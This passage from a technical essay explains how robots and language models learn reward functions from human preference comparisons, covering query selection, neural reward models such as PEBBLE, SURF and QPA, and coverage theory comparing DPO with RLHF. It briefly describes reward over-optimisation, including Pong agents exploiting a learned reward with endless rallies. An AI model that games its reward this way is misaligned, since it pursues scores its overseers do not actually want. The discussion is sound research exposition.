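At this error rate, the robot needs about five more answers for each extra feature. That is manageable for the eight features in Merker and colleagues' coffee scene, but not for a neural network with thousands of parameters if the robot had to determine each one. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) call preference learning very inefficient because it tries to recover a continuous, high-dimensional function from binary answers. They combine it with demonstrations, which can rule out many weights before the robot asks its first question.

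### Which pair to show next

Finding the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so these methods choose one question at a time. Sadigh and colleagues choose by *volume removal*. Before rescaling, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each set of weights by P(answer | w), and so removes a share 1 − P(answer | w) of it. The average of these shares is the volume that the answer removes. The robot looks for the pair that removes the most volume under whichever answer removes less:

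$$\max_{A,B}\;\min\left\{\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(A\mid w)],\;\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(B\mid w)]\right\}$$

Sadigh and colleagues proved that a robot that looks only one question ahead removes at least a share 1 − ε of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove, if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. With three times as many questions, it therefore removes at least 95 per cent of that volume.

Removed volume is a poor measure of what the robot has learned. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that showing the same trajectory twice maximises the expected volume removed. The user can only guess, so either answer has a probability of one half under every set of weights. The formula counts half the volume as removed, but rescaling returns the distribution to exactly what it was before. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal worked in earlier experiments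 because the search for the best pair tends to settle on other pairs, which score lower but are more informative.

They choose questions by *information gain* instead, which is the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. It can be written as

$$I=\underbrace{H(\text{answer})}_{\text{robot's uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\left[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\right]}_{\text{user's uncertainty}}$$

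A good question is one that the user can answer easily but the robot is uncertain about, meaning it can't predict her answer. The user's own uncertainty is high when she would hesitate even if she knew her own weights.

The user who might have either Ana's or Ben's weights shows how far the two measures can diverge:

| Pair shown | Ana picks A | Ben picks A | Volume removed, less helpful answer | Information gain |
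|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical paths | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A is 10 cm higher and 4 s slower | 73% | 12% | 0.43 | 0.30 bits |
| A is 20 cm higher and 8 s slower | 88% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.66 bits |

Volume removal ranks the useless question first. Information gain favours the pair with the larger differences, which Ana and Ben would both find easier to judge. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that can reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 divides the range in half, but nobody can see the difference.

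They tested both methods on four simulated tasks with 100 random sets of weights, and information gain learned faster on all of them. It reduced wrong answers most among the early questions. They also recruited 15 people for driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in shuffled order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks, and in both simulations they preferred the final behaviour those questions had produced. They had ranked the features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so ordinary users' answers may be less consistent. The user study didn't test random questions, so it can't show how either method would compare with them.

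### When questions stop being worth asking

Even well-chosen questions become less useful. After the four answers above, the robot knows that Ana would wait somewhere between 4 and 9.7 seconds for an extra 10 cm. The halving method would next ask about 6 seconds. By her own weights, 10 cm gains 3 points and 6 seconds lose 3 points, so her answer would in effect be random. Any search that closes in on her trade-off ends with such questions. The robot can make them easier by offering 30 cm for 18 seconds, because the scores then differ more if her true rate is 5 or 7 seconds per 10 cm. The arm's maximum height limits how far the robot can scale up the offer.

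One remedy is to let her answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues add a threshold δ to the choice model, and people tend not to notice differences in score smaller than δ. With δ = 1, she would give this answer 46 per cent of the time when two paths are equally good. The answer also helps the robot learn, because it suggests that her weights give the two paths similar scores. In simulation, offering this option consistently reduced wrong answers.

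They also derive a rule for when to stop. The designer assigns each question a penalty in bits, perhaps for the time it takes, and the robot subtracts this from the information it expects to gain. It stops when the result isn't positive for any available question. If the penalty is 0.1 bits per question, the robot should show Ana the 0.30-bit pair, but not a later one expected to yield 0.05 bits. Stopping at that point is optimal because asking other questions first can't increase the information a question is expected to provide.

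### Asking in batches

Ana also has to wait while the robot computes which question to ask. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* measured this delay on five simulated tasks. Selecting questions one at a time took between 79 and 189 seconds each, so 15 questions would keep her waiting for 20 to 47 minutes. Selecting ten at once cut the time to between 4 and 6 seconds per question. These times are from 2018 hardware, and part of the saving comes from generating candidate pairs in advance. With batches, though, the robot usually has to ask more questions, because it chooses all ten before Ana answers any of them.

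The ten highest-scoring pairs tend to be near-duplicates, so asking about all of them doesn't work well. If the robot is most unsure whether Ana would wait 6 seconds for 10 cm, the next-highest pairs will test 5.9 and 6.1 seconds. The best method on average, *successive elimination*, starts with the 200 highest-scoring pairs and repeatedly discards the less informative of the two most similar, until ten are left. The theoretical guarantee becomes weaker by a factor of ten, because the proof rests on the pessimistic assumption that the robot learns nothing from nine of the ten questions.

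In a synthetic test with noisy answers, batches learned faster than random questions and slower than one-at-a-time selection. On the lunar-landing and tossing tasks, however, one-at-a-time selection did poorly, probably because its search for the best pair got stuck. Ten people then answered 150 questions chosen by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing, with four features in each task. Both numbers are several times the ideal minimum of 19, but that minimum is based on the angle between weights, while the study's numbers are based on the resulting behaviour. Two of the ten people had unusual driving preferences: one preferred collisions to leaving the road, and the other treated some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The distributions over their weights were also wider than those of the others.

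### Rewards that aren't weighted sums

The weighted sum can fail even when its features are relevant. Suppose Ana prefers the cup at 20 cm to 10 cm, and also to 60 cm, because a fall from 60 cm would make a mess. At the same speed, a positive weight on height always ranks 60 cm above 20 cm, and a negative weight always ranks 10 cm above 20 cm. The designer could add the distance from 20 cm as a feature, but would have to know in advance what Ana wants.

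*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* drops this assumption. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over whole functions, in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. The robot needs a measure of similarity between trajectories, essentially

$$k(\xi_i,\xi_j)=\exp\left(-\theta\,\lVert\phi(\xi_i)-\phi(\xi_j)\rVert^2\right)$$

where θ sets how quickly similarity fades as the features diverge. If Ana likes a path at 20 cm, the estimated score at 21 cm rises almost as much, while the estimate at 60 cm barely moves. Each estimate also has a variance, which is large where she has answered few questions. After each answer, the robot approximates the updated distribution by a new Gaussian process centred on the most probable reward function. It can then choose the next question by information gain as before.

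A real Fetch robot took the shots at eight targets, in a form of mini-golf. Ten users privately gave the targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shots, which were also the two features. Under a weighted sum of these features, the best shot always lies at an edge of the possible range, so a user whose favourite target is in the middle can't teach the robot that preference. Each user answered 15 questions for each of three methods and five random test questions, then rated the best shot that each method had learned.

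| Reward model and questions | Correct predictions on test questions | Average rating of final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, selected by information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, selected by information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

Selecting the questions and allowing a more flexible reward both helped. The weighted sum with carefully chosen questions even got lower ratings than the Gaussian process with random ones. The accuracy figures are rough because there were only 50 test answers, but the ratings agree with them, and both advantages over the alternatives are statistically significant. In simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum, the simpler model learned faster at first, but the Gaussian process caught up. The Gaussian process needs a lot of computation when there are many features, and someone still has to choose those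 features.

### Do selected questions beat random ones?

The mini-golf experiment gives fairly clear evidence that selected questions work better than random ones, but only for ten users and two features. The size of the advantage also depends on the test. Most trajectories made from random actions are dull, with the car moving back and forth a little or the tossing robot missing its object. For the simulated comparisons, the Gaussian-process study therefore picked test trajectories spread out across the features. It warns that a large test set full of dull trajectories can make random questions look as good as selected ones, or better, because the random questions come from the same distribution as the test set. The choice seems right for Ana, who cares about the paths her robot will take, but it favours active selection.

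There is more reason for doubt when the reward model is a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested question selection on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. Computing information gain requires a distribution over the model's parameters, which is hard to maintain for a neural network. With 5,000 parameters, a full table of how their uncertainties are related would have 25 million entries.

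Zhou and Biyik reduce the problem to 200 dimensions. They first train the network on eight labelled pairs, recording its parameters as they change, and find the 200 directions that capture most of this movement. From then on, the parameters can move only along these directions. The robot keeps a Gaussian distribution over its position in this smaller space and updates it with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements:

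$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\mu+K\,(y-\hat y)$$

Here μ is the current best estimate, y is the user's answer coded as 0 or 1, and ŷ is the model's predicted probability that y is 1. K is larger when the model is less certain. The less probable the model had rated the user's answer, the more that answer changes the estimate. To choose a question, the robot samples 100 reward models from the distribution and computes the information gain for pairs in a pool of 150,000. The robot doesn't have to retrain on old answers, which made the method about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks.

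The researchers compared this method with four other ways to represent uncertainty, each with selected and with random questions. Simulated users answered 60 questions after the eight initial ones, and 5 to 15 per cent of their answers were wrong. The measure is the log-likelihood that the reward model gave to held-out answers, averaged over the course of learning:

| How the method represents uncertainty | Gain from selecting questions | p-value |
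|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a Gaussian around the best-fitting network) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling only the network's last layer | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Subspace filter | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off connections) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Selecting questions by information gain clearly helped three of the five methods. Zhou and Biyik write in one place that it made all five do better than they did with random questions, but their significance tests don't support this for dropout or the subspace filter. The new method does well mainly because it learns well from whatever questions it gets. It beat the ensemble by 0.05 when both used selected questions, and it would still be about 0.04 ahead if it used random questions and the ensemble used selected ones.

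The criterion for choosing questions also matters. Zhou and Biyik tried replacing information gain with either disagreement among the sampled models, which Christiano and colleagues used, or the entropy of the predicted answer. With either replacement, the two best methods did no better than with random questions. Entropy fails because it includes the robot's uncertainty from the formula above but doesn't subtract the user's, so it gives high scores to questions that Ana can answer only by guessing.

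The subspace filter may also have gained little because of the number of dimensions. In the two-feature example, the first random question is as good as the best one, and random questions fall behind only when the remaining range is narrow. In a space of 200 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so most new questions cut across the earlier ones and still remove a good share of the possibilities. Sixty answers are too few to reach the stage where selecting questions helps most. This explanation is idealised, since real trajectories vary mainly in a few ways, and it doesn't account for the ensemble's large gain.

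The advantage disappeared with human answers. Zhou and Biyik ran all five methods on crowd-sourced labels from an earlier benchmark, and none did better with selected questions than with random ones. None fitted the labels well either. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a model of one person's taste can't capture. That is plausible, but the simulated users also made mistakes the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and real people may not. Ana's case depends on which explanation is right, and telling them apart would take many answers from each of several people.

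The tests on real robot data are inconclusive. They used recordings from five WidowX arms on three manipulation tasks, such as moving a toy mushroom from a bowl to a table. The labels marked each successful attempt as better than a failed one, without anyone comparing the trajectories, so they reflect whether the arm completed the task and not how someone would like it done. Zhou and Biyik report that the subspace filter and last-layer sampling fitted these labels best, but they don't say whether selecting the questions helped. On three simulated tasks with camera images, selection improved the subspace filter overall, though the results varied by task.

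A better reward model also has to lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train policies by offline reinforcement learning, the policies performed about equally well, even though some reward models predicted answers much better than others. Offline reinforcement learning can hide such differences because, when the stored behaviour is already good, the policy mostly imitates it and the reward has little effect. A robot that plans each path directly from its estimate of Ana's weights has no stored behaviour to imitate, so errors in the weights directly affect its path. If it estimates that she would wait only 2 seconds for an extra 10 cm, it will carry the cup too low.

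## Why do neural reward models trained online still need thousands of answers?

A neural reward model suits tasks that a few hand-made features can't describe, but it needs far more answers. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) used between 2,500 and 50,000 answers per task to teach a simulated arm skills such as opening a window. These answers were collected during training and were about the robot's own behaviour, so learning online doesn't by itself keep the number low.

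### Many rewards fit the same answers

If height and time are the only features, Ana's choice of the higher, slower path must mean that she valued the extra height more than the time it took. A neural network also receives the arm's position, the gripper's opening and other inputs. If the arm also swung further left on the path she chose, her answer fits a reward for height, a reward for swinging left, and countless mixtures of the two. The robot needs more answers to tell these rewards apart.

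On Meta-World, an observation consists of 39 numbers and an action of four. Dividing each of the 39 into just "low" and "high" would give about 550 billion combinations. A network doesn't need an answer for each, because it tends to give similar inputs similar scores. But with few answers, the scores it gives to unfamiliar combinations depend heavily on its random starting parameters. PEBBLE's reward network has roughly 140,000 parameters for inputs of this size. It needs far fewer than five answers per parameter (700,000 in total), the rate for hand-made features in the previous section, because many parameter settings produce nearly the same scores.

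The policy also keeps changing. At first the arm moves at random, so the reward model can learn little from the early answers except that moving towards the window handle is better than moving away from it. Once the arm reaches the handle, those answers are little help with sliding the window open, and the robot needs new ones.

A robot with a motion planner avoids most of this trouble because the user's answers only have to show which way of doing the task they prefer. In PEBBLE, the answers had to teach the whole task to a robot that started with no skills. Thousands of answers is therefore a poor estimate of how many it would take to adjust a robot that already carries cups well.

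### PEBBLE step by step

**Exploration without reward.** For the first 10,000 time steps, PEBBLE asks no questions. It rewards the policy for reaching states unlike those it has visited before:

$$r_{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$$

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th closest of all the states recorded so far. The reward is large when that state is far away, so the arm spreads its movements over the space it can reach. The first questions can then show two clearly different movements instead of two sets of twitches.

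**Choosing queries.** PEBBLE then alternates between collecting answers and improving the policy. In the Meta-World runs with up to 10,000 labels, it collected answers to 64 questions every 2,400 steps, each comparing two ten-step clips. It trains three reward networks from different random starting points and uses their predictions to help choose the pairs. Suppose the three networks give clip A a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of being preferred. These predictions differ widely, so the answer will show that at least one is wrong. If all three predict 50 per cent, they consistently indicate a close choice, and the answer is probably less informative.

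Later work with PEBBLE usually selected pairs by this disagreement, whereas Lee and colleagues used the entropy of the predicted answer by default. Both criteria beat random selection on a simulated four-legged robot and generally on the harder arm tasks, but they made little difference on simpler tasks, such as closing a drawer.

Christiano and colleagues used reinforcement learning algorithms that learn only from the current policy's behaviour and so need a great deal of new experience. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, which can learn repeatedly from stored experience. However, the stored rewards came from older versions of the reward model. If an early version gave a lift to 20 cm a score of 0.2 and the latest gives it 0.8, the policy would keep learning from the old record to avoid the lift. PEBBLE therefore relabels the stored experience, recomputing the reward of every step each time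 the reward model changes. This takes computing time but no new answers or rollouts. On the four-legged robot, relabelling improved performance considerably, and the exploration phase improved it further.

With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in three walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a collection of simulated bodies. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer algorithm fell short of the true-reward version of that algorithm, even with up to 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched learning from the true reward on six Meta-World tasks, with these budgets:

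| Meta-World tasks | Labels allowed in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 2,500 to 10,000 |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 to 50,000 |

A person who took 3 to 5 seconds per answer, as Christiano and colleagues measured, would need 2 to 3.5 hours to give 2,500 answers and 42 to 69 hours to give 50,000. In these benchmarks, a script computed every answer from the task's known reward instead.

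Lee and colleagues also answered questions themselves, in separate trials. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 50 answers, compared with the 900 that Christiano and colleagues had used. The four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200. These trials are encouraging, but the people answering had designed the system, and there was no reward to measure the results against.

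### Getting more out of each answer

PEBBLE stores a great deal of behaviour that nobody has compared. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, put it to use by letting the reward model label some of the pairs itself. The model trains on such a *pseudo-label* only if its confidence p exceeds a threshold τ:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[p>\tau]\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudo}}$$

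The middle factor is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and λ weights the pseudo-labels. Park and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. In the Bradley-Terry model, a τ of 0.99 requires one clip to score 4.6 points higher than the other.

SURF's reward model can learn from its own predictions partly because SURF crops the clips at random, from 60 steps to between 45 and 55, after the model has labelled them. If the model is 99 per cent sure about the full clips and only 95 per cent sure about the cropped ones, training pushes the second prediction towards the first. SURF crops the clips that the teacher has compared in the same way, so one answer yields many slightly different examples. This assumes that cropping wouldn't change the teacher's answer, which is wrong if Ana rejected a path because the cup spilled in its last five steps and the crop removes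 those steps.

With 400 labels on Window Open, SURF performed as well as an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE was far behind at 400, and Park and colleagues note that it had needed 2,500 in its original tests. However, a person would have watched almost as much footage for SURF's 400 labels as for PEBBLE's 2,500. Each SURF label compared two 60-step clips, for a total of 48,000 steps, while each of PEBBLE's original labels compared two ten-step clips, for a total of 50,000. The comparison at 400 labels is better evidence for SURF because both methods used long clips. Park and colleagues' other Meta-World budgets went up to 10,000 labels, and the answers again came from a script.

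A robot can also use unlabelled experience to learn how its actions change its surroundings. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) trains part of the reward network to turn a state and an action into a short list of numbers from which a simple layer can predict the next state. Every recorded step provides a training example without an answer from the user. The preference labels train a second simple layer to turn the same numbers into a reward. If two different arm movements both lift the cup to 20 cm, the network can give them similar numbers, so an answer about one also informs the score of the other. In effect, the robot learns its own features and then fits something close to a weighted sum of them.

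Metcalf and colleagues tested two versions, using labels computed by scripts. The *distillation* version trains the network to predict its own internal representation of the next state. The *contrastive* version also requires the prediction to be closer to that representation than to those of other states. Each score below is a policy's reward as a share of the reward collected by a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over training.

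| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | Distillation | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
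| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | collapsed | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | collapsed | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | collapsed | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | collapsed | 0.47 |

Metcalf and colleagues claim that their method achieves with 50 labels what earlier methods achieved with 500. Their figures support this for PEBBLE only on four-legged walking. On the other two DMControl tasks, their method with 50 labels comes fairly close to PEBBLE's result with 500, which is still a large reduction in labels.

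The arm tasks benefit much less. Successive Meta-World observations look very similar, and the distillation version learned to encode every state identically, which makes the next state trivial to predict but the features useless. The contrastive version avoids this, but on Sweep Into it does no better than SURF. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that more complex tasks still need relatively many labels.

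### Asking about what the robot does now

PEBBLE and SURF choose pairs of clips from everything the robot has done so far. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this wastes many of the questions. They demonstrated the problem with a task in which a point must cross a flat square to reach a goal, with only eight labels for all of training. Both random selection and ensemble disagreement usually chose clips from places the current policy no longer visited. The answers may have improved the reward model overall but did little to improve the policy's next movements.

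Their method, query-policy alignment (QPA), asks only about recent behaviour. On most tasks it picks pairs at random from the last ten trajectories, using a single reward network and no measure of uncertainty. Half of the experience it uses to improve the policy is also recent, and it crops each labelled pair in 20 ways. A simple bound motivates the approach:

$$\text{error in the policy's estimated value}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

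ε is the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy produces, γ is the discount on future rewards, and α is the error in estimating long-run value from the learned reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to one whole point. Errors in places the policy never visits don't enter the bound. It covers only the value of the current policy, however, and doesn't show that the robot will find a better way of acting elsewhere. Hu and colleagues tested this worry by drawing 20 or 50 per cent of the questions from the whole history, and performance fell.

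They then compared the methods with scripted answers. The first four rows give the reward collected, and the last three give success rates:

| Task | Labels | True reward | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 949 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 925 | 491 | 458 | 670 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 503 | 28 | 45 | 79 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 333 | 467 |
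| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 100% | 74% | 51% | 80% |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 92% | 58% | 47% | 65% |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 100% | 80% | 50% | 84% |

QPA has the highest average among the preference methods in every row. But on the arm tasks, it leads PEBBLE by only 5 to 7 percentage points, and most of these success rates have standard deviations of about 40 points over five training runs. SURF does worse than PEBBLE on all three arm tasks, although it beat PEBBLE in Park and colleagues' tests. The number of answers needed also depends heavily on the body. The humanoid, which has 21 controls, learned almost nothing from 5,000 answers, while the two-legged walker, which has six, did well with 100.

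Recent behaviour may therefore help explain why questions that seem informative often do no better than random ones. When Hu and colleagues changed only where PEBBLE's questions came from, the algorithm learned considerably better on three DMControl tasks.

### Where the lowest budgets stand

QPA's advantage did not hold in a later comparison on Meta-World. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested QPA and PEBBLE on six arm tasks with scripted answers, and both averaged 53 per cent success after a million steps. QPA succeeded 90 per cent of the time on Door Lock but only 26 per cent on Window Close.

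SENIOR chooses clips in which the arm clearly moves, then pairs those that move in different directions. This avoids pairs of nearly motionless clips, which Ana could only guess about. The method also rewards the robot for exploring rarely visited states that resemble the preferred behaviour. Adding these changes to PEBBLE raised average success from 53 to 86 per cent. Meta-Reward-Net is a related method that also adjusts the reward model according to how well the policy's value estimates fit the answers. Adding the same changes to it raised average success from 54 to 97 per cent.

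Ni and colleagues argue that people find their pairs easier to judge. Easier judgments can't explain the gain in simulation, where a script calculates exactly which clip is better, however similar the two are. That gain must come from more relevant clips, better exploration, or both. With human teachers, easier comparisons might add to the gain.

They also tested smaller budgets, starting at 150 labels, on Door Lock and Window Open. The budgets tested on Window Open have fallen from 2,500 labels in 2021 to 400 in 2022 and a few hundred or less in 2025. Even smaller budgets have mostly been used on much simpler problems. For example, *PB²* (2025) trains a population of policies to get more varied behaviour. It uses 4 to 20 simulated answers to learn to move a point around a plane or a maze.

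The largest recent reductions in the number of answers needed on Meta-World come from using outside knowledge. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that measures how well a camera image matches a description such as "open the door". This model proposes a label for each pair, which the system then checks against the reward model's prediction. The system keeps the label if the reward model gives it a high probability and reverses it if the probability is extremely low. For cases in between, the system can ask an "oracle", which may be a person or a larger vision-language model.

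Ghosh and colleagues report that this method matches PEBBLE with 50 to 80 per cent fewer oracle labels. If PEBBLE needed 2,500 labels, this method would need 500 to 1,250. That count excludes the huge number of captioned images from which the matching model has already learned what an open door looks like, although it hasn't learned how high Ana wants her cup.

Simulated arm tasks that once took thousands of labels can now take hundreds, but the harder ones can still take thousands when the reward model starts from scratch. Pretraining it on other tasks can also reduce the number. Nearly all the low label counts also come from experiments with scripted teachers that never misjudge a clip. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that many of these studies build on, includes simulated teachers that make mistakes, such as one that reverses 10 per cent of its answers. With perfect answers, SURF led PEBBLE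 by 0.09 on average in Metcalf and colleagues' tests. When they averaged over several kinds of teacher, including unreliable ones, SURF's lead was only 0.01, while the contrastive dynamics model still led by 0.15. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because the second covers a wider set of conditions, but SURF could plausibly reinforce a teacher's mistakes because it trains on its own confident predictions.

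## Why might a fresh comparison teach more than a stored one?

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, robots learned faster when the questions were about their recent behaviour. There is a fair amount of theory on why fresh comparisons might teach more than stored ones, but researchers developed nearly all of it for language models, so applying it to Ana's robot takes some care.

A policy can't learn much about behaviour that hardly ever appears in its data. Suppose the reference policy lifts the cup above 20 cm once in 1,000 attempts, and Ana wants it to do so every time. The probability that 500 stored rollouts include at least one such lift is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Raising that probability to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 rollouts, which would contain only about three high lifts to ask Ana about.

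### Coverage

*Coverage* compares how often a policy π produces each trajectory with how often that trajectory turns up in the stored data. If μ is the distribution the data came from, then

$$C(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\tau}\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}$$

If we treat all the high lifts as one path, a policy that always takes it has C = 1,000, because the reference takes it once in 1,000 attempts. Coverage is perfect when C is 1 and gets worse as C grows.

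C limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. If the average squared error is 0.01 on the stored behaviour, it is at most 0.01 × C on the new policy's behaviour. With C = 1,000, this limit is 10, which allows an error of about 3 points on the high lift, more than the 1-point difference between the two paths Ana compared at the start.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used coverage to separate DPO from RLHF. They define *global coverage* as a limit on C that holds for every possible policy, and *local coverage* as a limit that holds only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The data comes from the reference policy in both cases. They prove that

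$$\text{shortfall of DPO}\lesssim C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad \text{shortfall of RLHF}\lesssim C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The shortfall is how far the policy falls below the best value of the KL-penalised objective, and ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the stored behaviour. Local coverage is never worse than global coverage and can be much better. Song and colleagues also prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage, because some policies fit the stored comparisons almost perfectly and still perform arbitrarily badly.

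A version of their counterexample fits the coffee robot. Suppose the reference takes only two paths, A and B, and never goes through the laptop. The best policy takes A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. Now consider a policy that takes A 54 per cent of the time, B 36 per cent, and goes through the laptop the remaining 10 per cent. It has exactly the same DPO loss, because the ratio of A to B hasn't changed. With β = 0.5, both implicit rewards are only 0.05 points too low. RLHF would rule this policy out, because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own rollouts, including the trips through the laptop. The penalty for a path that the reference never takes is infinite. (Most real reference policies give every path some tiny probability, so the penalty would be large but finite.)

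The proofs treat a whole response as a single action. They assume that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards, that the learned reward is accurate on average over the stored data, and that RLHF finds the best policy for its reward model. They also assume that the reward model's scores are bounded, which designers can ensure by clipping them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that without this bound, RLHF would fail on the same counterexample as DPO. DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound, so part of the theoretical gap between the two methods comes from the clipping.

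Local coverage can also be poor. The theorem requires local coverage to hold for every policy with a KL divergence up to 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest absolute score. If scores run from −5 to 5 and β = 0.5, the limit is 20. A policy that always makes the 1-in-1,000 lift has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which is within the limit, so the local C is also at least 1,000. The theorem therefore guarantees little for RLHF on the lift that Ana wants.

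### Fresh behaviour and fresh labels

When Song and colleagues call RLHF "online", they mean that it collects new rollouts. Nobody labels those rollouts, and the reward model stays fixed. Fresh behaviour and fresh labels are separate things, and methods can have either one without the other:

| Method | Rollouts of the current policy | New labels during training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | No |
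| RLHF with a fixed reward model | Yes | No |
| Questions about a bank of stored trajectories (Merker and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| RLHF as Christiano and colleagues ran it | Yes | Yes |

Fresh behaviour has some value even without labels. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO and computed it on new, unlabelled outputs. On a summarisation task with a small language model, this reduced divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent. The new outputs helped keep the model close to the reference model but contained no information about what people like, and the method still did worse than full RLHF.

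That missing information leads to *reward over-optimisation*, in which a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising but people like its behaviour no better, or like it less. The endless Pong rallies in Christiano and colleagues' experiment are an example. This can happen even if the reward model's errors are random and average zero. Suppose the robot can choose among 1,000 unfamiliar paths that Ana likes equally, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring path will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average. With ten paths, the average would be about 1.5 points. Searching more paths therefore finds larger errors, and scoring new rollouts with the same model repeats them.

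New labels can correct the mistake quickly. The reward model predicts that Ana will prefer the overrated path to an ordinary one 96 per cent of the time, but she has no preference. If she rejects it in two out of four comparisons, the prediction looks very doubtful, since it implies a less than 1 per cent chance of two or more rejections. A stored dataset is unlikely to contain this correction, because nobody knew which path the model would overrate until the policy found it.

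### Reaching rare behaviour in steps

A robot that collects labels in rounds doesn't have to wait for a 1-in-1,000 lift. Suppose its lifts average 10 cm and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.24 cm, which puts one in 1,000 above 20 cm. In each round, it makes 50 lifts and shows them to Ana in 25 pairs, and she always picks the higher one. The robot then shifts its average to match the average height of the lifts she picked and keeps the same standard deviation.

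| Rounds completed | Labels so far | Average height | Attempts above 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 cm | 0.1% |
| 1 | 25 | 11.8 cm | 0.6% |
| 2 | 50 | 13.7 cm | 2.5% |
| 3 | 75 | 15.5 cm | 8% |
| 4 | 100 | 17.3 cm | 20% |
| 5 | 125 | 19.1 cm | 39% |

The robot has made 250 attempts by the end. If all of them had used the reference policy, the probability of at least one high lift would have been 22 per cent. Rho and colleagues' real arm raised its carrying height in much the same way.

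The example depends on the robot continuing to vary its attempts around the new average. If it only copied the lifts Ana picked, the share above 20 cm could at most double each round, reaching about 3 per cent after five rounds.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that DPO can benefit from this effect when it collects new labels on its own behaviour in every round. If each batch is large enough, the updated policy lands closer to the ideal one, where coverage is better, so the next batch is more informative. Their measure of coverage compares how much the features vary, and not how often individual trajectories occur. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the numbers of labels needed are

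$$n_{\text{stored}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{rounds}}\approx\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

Here ε is the acceptable error in the policy's parameters, R is how far the ideal parameters may be from the starting ones, and C is the worst coverage within that distance. C can be as large as about e^R. Using that value gives:

| C | Acceptable error ε | Labels, stored data | Labels, repeated rounds |
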